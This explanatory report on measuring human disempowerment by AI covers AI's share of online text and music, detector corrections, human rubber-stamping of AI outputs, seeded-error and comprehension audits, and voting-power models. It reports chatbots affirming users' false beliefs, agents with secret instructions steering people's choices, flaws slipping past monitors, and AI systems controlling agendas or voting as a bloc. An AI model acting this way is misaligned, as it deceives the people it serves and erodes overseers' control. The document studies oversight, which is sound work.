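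The production share also depends on which tracks a platform deletes. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. The deletions will lower AI's share of the catalogue without changing what people listen to.

Listeners can't supply the missing figures themselves. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users surveyed by Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Yet of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. The two groups are different people, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap. The 57% figure doesn't measure how much AI music people have, because it includes anyone with even one AI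 track among 2,000.

### How much text AI writes

Estimates for text range from 9% to 50%, mostly because they count different things.

The marketing agency Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and found that AI had written most of the text in about half of those published since early 2025. That share had stopped growing by March 2026. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted old pages as well. They found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on 35% of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% applies to an unusual part of the web.

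*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate for the web as a whole, based on 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for detection errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. This rise is compatible with Graphite's plateau, because if AI writes a steady half of new articles, its share of all articles keeps rising as new ones are added.

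Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that researchers used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts in 2024.

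| What the estimate counts | Period | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| New English articles, mostly AI-written (Graphite) | early 2026 | about 50% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 35% |
| All English pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 10% |
| All pages, any language (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | about 24% |
| US newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | summer 2025 | about 9% |
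| Biomedical abstracts (Kobak and colleagues) | 2024 | at least 13.5% |

All of these are shares of what is produced. A count of pages gives a page on a Swedish rabbit breeder's site the same weight as one on the Financial Times site. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many important sites link to them, which comes closer to measuring attention. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most-linked sites and 5.8% on government sites. People therefore probably read less AI text than the 24% figure suggests, although links are only a rough guide to what people read.

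Search engines filter the web further. An earlier Graphite study found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google Search and 82% of those that appeared in ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). Those results include older articles, so they aren't directly comparable with the half of new articles that AI writes, but the algorithms seem to favour human writing. A reader who finds everything through Google could read mostly human work while an algorithm selects all of it. If the worry is agenda control, the share that the algorithm selects matters more than the 14% that AI wrote, and for this reader that share would have been 100% before ChatGPT too.

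### Correcting a detector's count

Nobody can check five million pages by hand, so researchers use detectors. Some learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing, while others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Two numbers describe a detector's errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone.

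The flagged pages are a mixture of AI pages it caught and human pages it flagged by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 10% of pages. The true share of AI-written pages is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, AI would have written about 67, of which the detector flags 53. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 933 human pages, so nearly half of its 100 flags are mistakes.

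When AI text is rare, the estimate of its share depends heavily on specificity. In this example, the true share would be 10.3% if specificity were 98%, but zero if it were 90%, because false positives alone would then account for every flag.

Researchers also have to measure a detector's error rates on the kind of text they are studying. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of human text in standard tests. On web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 such pages, so the main detector's flags were mistakes. A researcher who saw 30% of bilingual pages flagged and assumed a 1% error rate would wrongly conclude that AI wrote many of them. With the measured 28.5% error rate and a sensitivity of 72%, the true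 share would be about 3%.

The share of AI text that the detector misses is harder to estimate. The detector caught 72% of AI text in one English test collection but only 36% in a multilingual one, and most of the AI text in those two collections came from models of around 2023. If newer models are harder to detect, even the corrected 24% is too low.

Correcting for detector errors doesn't reconcile every estimate. Visokay and colleagues put AI's share of English-only pages at 32.8%, over three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier with the same detector. Pew Research Center, which published the lower figure, didn't correct for errors, but the detector flagged only about 1% of its pages from before ChatGPT. For the true share to be 32.8%, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages. The two teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page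 and extracted text differently, so they may not have measured the same thing. Each series is probably a better guide to the trend than to the level.

### Text that people and AI write together

The formula assumes that every page was written either by a human or by AI. Much writing is now a mix of both, so the AI share is undefined until someone decides what counts as AI writing. Visokay and colleagues count a page if AI edited it, whereas Graphite counts it only if AI produced most of the text. Graphite also didn't test its detectors on AI drafts that people had rewritten.

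One test collection contains 258 English texts that people wrote with current models, and it records how much the person and the model each contributed. In the median text, the model produced 77% of the words and word fragments. Of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, one flagged 94% of these texts and the other flagged 34%. The detectors respond to different degrees of AI involvement, so neither result is simply wrong.

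Even a perfect record of who wrote each word would not show who supplied the ideas, which matters most for influence. A campaigner might dictate her whole argument and have AI turn it into clean prose, so that AI writes 95% of the words but supplies none of the ideas. A columnist might ask AI what to think about a new tax and then type every word himself. As with decisions, it would be better to record separately who chose the subject, who supplied the argument and who wrote the sentences, though only the writers or their software could provide this information.

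### Disempowerment in single conversations

The columnist's case involves his judgement, so a researcher would have to read his conversation with the AI to detect it. *Who's in Charge?* is the largest study to look for such cases in AI conversations. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

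The study looks for three kinds of distortion, all of which could affect someone using an AI assistant to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really believe that. Or she might understand and value the forest, but have the assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position.

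The definition deliberately excludes losing a skill unless the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars, for example, doesn't count for someone who has GPS. Deferring to an expert doesn't count by itself, and neither does losing power in society. A person could see the world accurately and act on her own values in every chat but still have no say over an economy that no longer depends on her work.

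The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai over one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe. Anthropic published the rates:

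| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. An average over all conversations would therefore fall if programmers used Claude more, even if its advice to everybody else stayed the same.

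When Claude gave a verdict on whether a user was in the wrong, or a complete script for a text to a partner, the user had usually asked for it. Claude most often distorted people's beliefs by affirming what they already thought rather than by inventing facts.

The ratings are less exact than the table suggests. In a test set, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. By the correction formula, if Claude wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported severe cases of belief distortion. The screening step instead lowers the count, because it misses a little over 10% of the relevant conversations.

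### Potential and confirmed harm

All of these rates measure the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did next. The paper compares this with doctors. Most don't disempower their patients, but they have the potential to because they control the treatment and much of what patients know about it.

The researchers looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about a tenth of the share with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% and none of distorted value judgements. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret a message have no particular reason to come back and tell Claude, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing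 them. The data also doesn't link a user's conversations, so it can't show dependence that builds up over months.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to measure the trend the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so changes in the mix of topics can't fully explain the increase.

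A change in who gives ratings could explain the rise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential, and 200 of the others are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates those failures and users no longer rate those conversations, the share rises from 5% to 6.25% (50 of 800), although nobody has become more dependent. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, and the trend is too weak to count as evidence that people are losing their judgement to AI.

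Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but users who had acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. User satisfaction therefore cannot be used to detect distorted beliefs, and may even be higher when they are present. Companies also use such preferences in training. The researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Selecting responses this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

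### Companionship

Kulveit and colleagues proposed relationships between people and AI as one indicator, and *Who's in Charge?* reports some figures for Claude. About one conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment, in which users said things like "I don't know who I am without you", and one in 2,500 showed severe dependence. In conversations with at least moderate attachment, people most often used Claude as a substitute therapist, but using it as a romantic partner was also common. Nearly all were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had made up.

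These rates are shares of conversations, so one person who talks to an AI partner twenty times a day counts as much as twenty people who each ask for one recipe. People who want a companion may well choose an app designed for it, so the rate on Claude can't be used as an estimate of the rate in a country. A survey could ask a random sample of adults whom they last told about a serious problem, and whether they had anyone else to tell. The second question matters because AI can add to a person's human company or replace it. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's human support had collapsed, but the transcripts don't show whether the collapse or the dependence came first.

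Experiments can separate cause from effect better. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025), neither of which found lasting benefits to well-being. Luettgau and colleagues also report in their title that people "readily follow personal advice from AI". That result is more important for measuring influence, because a lonely person with an AI companion may change whose advice they take without becoming worse off.

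### Borrowed words and borrowed opinions

Bestvater and colleagues found that some features typical of AI writing had become more common on web pages since 2023. Em dashes were about twice as frequent, and the use of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. This could mean that people have started to write like AI or that AI has written more of the pages, and these counts can't separate the two. Doing so would require language that AI can't have drafted, such as unscripted talk on live radio or essays from supervised exams.

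If people have picked up AI's vocabulary, they have lost little, since languages borrow words all the time. It would be more serious if AI narrowed what people say, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* cites two 2024 papers in which AI assistance made people's ideas or writing more alike. But Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found no significant evidence that the growth of AI text had made writing on the internet less stylistically diverse, according to their abstract, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026). Assistance might make each user's work more conventional without yet affecting the web as a whole, or the effect might be too small for their method to detect.

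AI's influence on people's opinions is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear about culture. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with help from a language model that favoured one side of an issue expressed views closer to that side. But they may not have believed what they wrote, since someone in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence they disagree with. A stronger test would randomly assign people to assistants with different leanings, then ask for their views a month later, without the assistant. Researchers would also tell participants about their assistant's leaning and check whether their views changed back.

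Model updates can be used to look for the same effect in a whole population. Suppose one company's new model describes nuclear power noticeably more favourably than the old one did, and a rival's doesn't. Pollsters who already ask about nuclear power could also ask which assistant people use, and compare how the two groups' views change over the following year. If only the first company's users changed their views, that would be much better evidence that people had lost influence over culture than any count of AI-written pages, particularly if none of those users knew the model had changed.

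## Testing whether human review is real

The columnist who asks AI what to think and then types every word himself has a counterpart in many offices: the official who signs whatever the software recommends. In both cases the record credits a person, so a decision share based on such records will be too low. Suppose 30% of an agency's decisions have no reviewer, and reviewers rubber-stamp 60% of the rest:

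share in effect unreviewed = 30% + (70% × 60%) = 72%

The agency can look up the 30% in its files, but it has to test its reviewers to find the 60%. The cheapest tests use logs the software already keeps, while the most expensive involve asking people to explain what they approved.

### Time per case

Case software often records when a reviewer opened a file and when they approved the result. If the gap is too short for anyone to have read the file, the review didn't happen.

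The best-known example comes from US health insurance. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check claims for routine tests. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal. Internal documents showed that the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. A former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 refusals in ten seconds.

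Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it helped doctors get paid faster. Cigna also said the process covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, it paid 94% of these claims automatically, and the refusals made up less than 1% of all its claims. Patients had already had the treatment, and their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's account that mismatched claims went to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time.

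Matching codes is an algorithm, but it follows a fixed rule, so the case is evidence about human review, not AI. The criticism is about the claims that doctors were supposed to review, so the 94% figure doesn't rebut it. Sending doctors up to 50 claims at a time is also consistent with the former doctor's account. Appeals were unlikely to correct many mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One patient who appealed, a physician, waited seven months before an outside reviewer found that his $350 blood test had been necessary.

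A congressional committee later asked Cigna how many claims each doctor had refused and how often appeals had succeeded, ProPublica reported. Those figures would help show whether the fast refusals were also wrong. The courts haven't settled that question either. In March 2025 a federal judge let patients pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, partly because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate medical need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

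A very short time per case is good evidence that the reviewer didn't check it carefully. One second is too short to read a medical file, and the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target is too short to check much. A longer time, such as ten minutes, doesn't prove that anyone read the file, because the reviewer may have left it open during a phone call. It also helps to compare the time spent on easy and hard cases, because a reviewer who spends as long on a two-page file as on a 200-page one probably isn't reading either.

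### Override rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is also cheap to calculate, since it needs only the AI's recommendation and the final decision. But it mixes up the quality of the AI with the quality of the review:

override rate = (AI error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct outputs × share wrongly overridden)

If reviewers never override a correct output, a 2% override rate could mean that the AI system errs in 2% of cases and reviewers catch every error, or that it errs in 20% of cases and reviewers catch a tenth of the errors. Over 1,000 decisions, reviewers would miss no errors in the first scenario and 180 in the second.

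A higher override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are checking either. If a manager told them to override 5% of outputs, they could comply by rejecting one in twenty at random. Reviewers who are really checking will override wrong outputs much more often than correct ones, so an analyst needs to know what share of each they overrode.

Experimenters can measure both because they know which outputs are wrong. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that, unknown to them, had hidden instructions to give either correct or wrong answers. In one experiment with 359 people, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They therefore overrode 20.2% of wrong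 answers and 7.3% of correct ones. If reviewers in an office behaved the same way, the formula would give these results:

| AI error rate | Override rate | Share of overrides that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.6% | 95% |
| 20% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 50% | 13.8% | 27% |

A tenfold rise in AI errors, from 2% to 20%, would raise the override rate by little more than two percentage points. The office might not notice. (Real reviewers would probably trust the system less if it failed more often, so the rate might rise somewhat faster than this.)

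### How readily people defer

*Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) reports that participants who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, consulting it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. People who care only about getting the right answer therefore often have good reason to defer to AI. But access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time, so they had less reason to suspect that deferring was a mistake.

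Bonuses and instant feedback helped people reject wrong advice, but they still accepted more than half of it. In an experiment with 450 people, half got a 20-cent bonus and were told at once whether each answer was right. The share of wrong advice that participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%, PsyPost reports. Most offices can't offer instant feedback, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

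Puzzles with small prizes might exaggerate how much professionals defer. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
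|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had a real image in front of them, so measuring how long they spent on each case might well have revealed no problem. The drop may be smaller in practice, since hospitals would be unlikely to keep using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

Training and explanations don't reliably solve the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients after completing a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them image-based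 explanations did not significantly reduce the effect.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A benefits office therefore can't assume that the 20% catch rate from a puzzle experiment applies to its own reviewers. It has to test them, and asking them is not enough. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted the influence, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on their professional judgement.

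### Seeded errors

A seeded-error test applies the experimenters' method to people doing their ordinary jobs. The tester mixes cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue, counts how many they catch, and removes any they miss before those cases can do harm.

US regulators already require such tests in other fields, as Apollo points out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners notice. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, and face sanctions if they don't. The airport test measures whether an individual is paying attention, while the laboratory test covers the whole process that produces a result, including the equipment.

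The catch rate can supply the missing number in the effective share. Suppose reviewers catch 32% of seeded errors in their normal work, but 80% when they know it is a test and have plenty of time. If rubber-stamping catches no errors, the reviewers properly examined 32 ÷ 80 = 40% of the cases and rubber-stamped the other 60%.

If the tester also includes cases known to be correct, they can estimate how often the AI is wrong using the same correction that researchers apply to AI-text detectors, treating an override like a flagged page. Suppose reviewers override 5% of outputs in their ordinary work, 2% of the known-correct cases and 32% of the seeded errors. The AI's estimated error rate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.32 − 0.02) = 10%. In 1,000 decisions, the AI would make 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 32 and miss 68. They would also overturn 18 correct decisions. These estimates depend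 on the seeded errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. If the seeded errors are too obvious, the test will overstate the share of errors reviewers catch and understate the AI's error rate.

Planting more errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise. At a catch rate of 32%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way with 50 planted errors, and between six and seven with 200. But in an office where AI makes ten errors a week, adding 50 more in one week would change the reviewers' work, so it is better to plant about one a week for a year.

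Apollo wants AI companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It has already run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

A combined miss rate for monitors and human reviewers would need to be broken down. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, monitors flag 90 and send them all to people, and people recognise 45. The combined miss rate is 55%, but the monitors missed only 10 flaws and the people missed 45. Since people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, they would never see most of the planted flaws that monitors miss. A tester who wants to learn about the reviewers should put flaws directly into the queue they read.

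Apollo also suggests giving executives flawed AI proposals for decisions that the company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and counting how many they override. It cites an Anthropic trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The agents' effect depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. Apollo's test covers the approvals that matter most, but there are few of them. With one flawed proposal a quarter, executives who catch only half of such flaws would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four in a year.

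One objection to all seeded-error tests is that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo accepts this and thinks the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. The objection is strongest against tests that are announced and held once a year. Airport screeners could see a fictitious weapon on any shift, so their behaviour under test should be closer to normal. The tests may also keep them alert, which benefits passengers but means that an old score is a poor guide to how reviewers perform once the testing stops.

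Reviewers could also pass the test by running every case through a second AI system. Some organisations might accept that, but AI would then be catching the errors, and the reviewers might understand no more than before.

### Checks of what reviewers understand

Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) quotes this remark and proposes a direct test of understanding, in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral student.

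1. The auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models. They pick some at random and others because there are signs that nobody looked closely.
2. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at notice too short for cramming.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
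4. The auditors grade the team as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to be able to explain each important aspect, and the understanding has to date from when the team approved the work.
5. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

The team needs to understand the design, the software and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that.

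Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining reviewer attention in proposed code changes in 2,135 public repositories from AI developers. Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level, and for changes with traces of AI use they fell to 36%. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code over the same period, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, but across far more code. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since good code needs fewer of them. Still, tracking only the share of changes reviewed would have shown hardly any decline.

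Comprehension audits are expensive, but it doesn't take many to detect a serious problem. If a fraction f of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. But finding a failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 25%, so a company that did 17 audits each quarter would need years to learn much about how its failure rate was changing.

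No AI company has tried the scheme, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for fees or access may hesitate to halt its releases, and a company racing its competitors will want to lower the pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues would protect staff from punishment for failing, so that they don't hide what they don't know. They would also prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company doesn't choose. Without such a rule, the companies facing the most competition would probably have the weakest audits.

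### Problems that nobody fixes

A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that testing overseers with planted errors misses failures of the institution around them. Even when reviewers catch an error, managers may not want to act on the warning because doing so could create legal liability, or they may act too late. If reviewers catch 90% of errors but managers act in time on only a third of those, the institution stops only 30% of errors.

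Testers can partly meet this objection by following each planted error past the reviewer until someone stops the decision, and recording how long that takes. This works only if the managers don't know which warnings are tests. The test also can't detect a problem that the institution has decided to accept. A former executive told ProPublica that before Cigna adopted PxDx, the people designing it thought such fast refusals might fall into a legal grey zone, so they asked the legal department, which told them to go ahead.

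## Measuring who can change the outcome

A city planning committee of five people might approve every proposal its AI system makes for a year. If each decision is credited to whoever proposed the option, the AI's share of decisions is 100%. But if any three members could vote down the next proposal, and would know when they should, the committee has lost little control. Another committee might reject one proposal in ten and still be unable to get the option most of its members want. Telling these committees apart requires measuring who could have changed the outcome, regardless of who made the decision.

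### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the US research organisation RAND, express this idea mathematically using social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's exact version, given in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023), a coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the larger group also ranks that option higher, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive.

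Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition, meaning how many of their members are people. A committee of five that decides by majority shows how these differ. Any three members can settle a vote, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace the members one at a time, the coalitions change as follows:

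| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, each of the ten minimal coalitions includes a person, so the three people can block any proposal by voting together. They can also pass any proposal this way. With three AI members, one coalition is all AI and can decide alone. The two remaining people can't pass or block anything unless an AI member votes with them. The number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same in both cases, so the change can be detected only by looking at who belongs to them.

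The three AI members might not use this power. They may disagree with each other as often as people do if they run on different models and have different instructions, but three copies of one model would probably disagree less often. An analyst should therefore also record how often the AI members vote together against the human members.

Replacing members with AI combines two of the three pathways by which Moon and Boudreaux think AI reduces human agency: human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in the decision, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Either can happen without the other. For example, if the committee shrinks from five people to three because AI does most of the preparation, any two people can settle a vote that used to take three. This changes two of the metrics, as coalition size falls from three to two and the number of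 coalitions falls from ten to three. Composition stays the same because every coalition is still entirely human.

### Why voting power indices miss the change

The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the best-known measure of voting power in 1954. A member's score on their index is the share of all possible voting orders in which that member's vote completes the majority. In a committee of five members with one vote each, the third vote completes the majority. Each member comes third in a fifth of the orders, so each has a power of one fifth. The Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member could defeat a proposal by switching from yes to no, gives the same answer.

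Every member's power is still one fifth after the third AI system joins. Adding up the AI members' scores doesn't help much, because the total rises from 40% to 60%, the same increase as when any other AI system joins. The index therefore doesn't show when AI becomes able to decide alone.

Treating members who always vote together as one voter partly fixes this. Two copies of the same model then form a bloc with two votes. The bloc completes the majority in half of the orderings, so it has 50% of the power instead of 40%. Three copies have 100%, leaving the two people with none. But the committee's rules don't show which members form a bloc, so the analyst needs voting records or tests to find out.

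### Choosing the options

The third pathway, agenda control, doesn't require AI to have a vote. Suppose all five committee members are people again, and they have money for a park, a library or a clinic.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Two | Library | Clinic | Park |
| One | Clinic | Park | Library |

In a majority vote among five people, the park would beat the library 3–2, the library would beat the clinic 4–1, and the clinic would beat the park 3–2. If an AI system chooses which two projects reach the vote, it can make any of the three win. To get the clinic, for example, it offers the clinic and the park. It can do this even though it has no votes, all ten minimal winning coalitions are human, and each person's voting power is one fifth whichever project wins.

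Preferences don't often form a circle like this, but an AI system can also change the result by leaving out the option most members would have chosen. Members who can add their own options are much better protected, if they know enough to think of the missing option.

Political scientists had a similar argument about the European Union, where the European Commission proposes most laws and other institutions vote on them. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, objected that no index, however sophisticated, could account for who holds agenda-setting power. Defenders of the indices use them to judge whether voting rules are fair before anyone knows what the voters will want. That use is reasonable, but it doesn't help to detect the influence of an AI system that drafts the shortlist.

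In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people never learn about the options AI excludes. An organisation could detect it by having a member of staff restore the best option that AI left out in a random sample of decisions. If the committee chose the restored option in 15 of 100 decisions, the original shortlists would have changed about 15% of those outcomes. The organisation should run the same experiment on shortlists that people wrote, since civil servants also influence what ministers see. Neither experiment would detect good options that nobody had thought of.

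### One coalition that decides everything

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a group is from that state. If the coalition has one member, that member is what Arrow called a dictator. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Any such rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people compare those two must make one voter a dictator.

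Arrow's theorem doesn't mean that committees drift towards dictatorship. It doesn't cover majority voting, which can rank options in a circle, as it did with the park, the library and the clinic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists now study the trade-offs between decision procedures instead of reading Arrow's result as purely negative.

Distance from the end state is an incomplete warning sign because it measures how concentrated power is, not who holds it. A company whose founder holds 51% of the votes has already reached the end state without any AI. If a thousand AI systems settled everything by majority vote among themselves, they would have a vast number of minimal coalitions and appear very far from the end state, even though no person could change anything. An analyst therefore also has to look at who belongs to the coalitions.

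The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the group. Considered alone, a committee with three AI members appears to be outside human control, but a city council made up of people may be able to dismiss all three at its next meeting. The analyst therefore needs to count the decisive coalitions for changing the rules separately.

### Power as a range of goals

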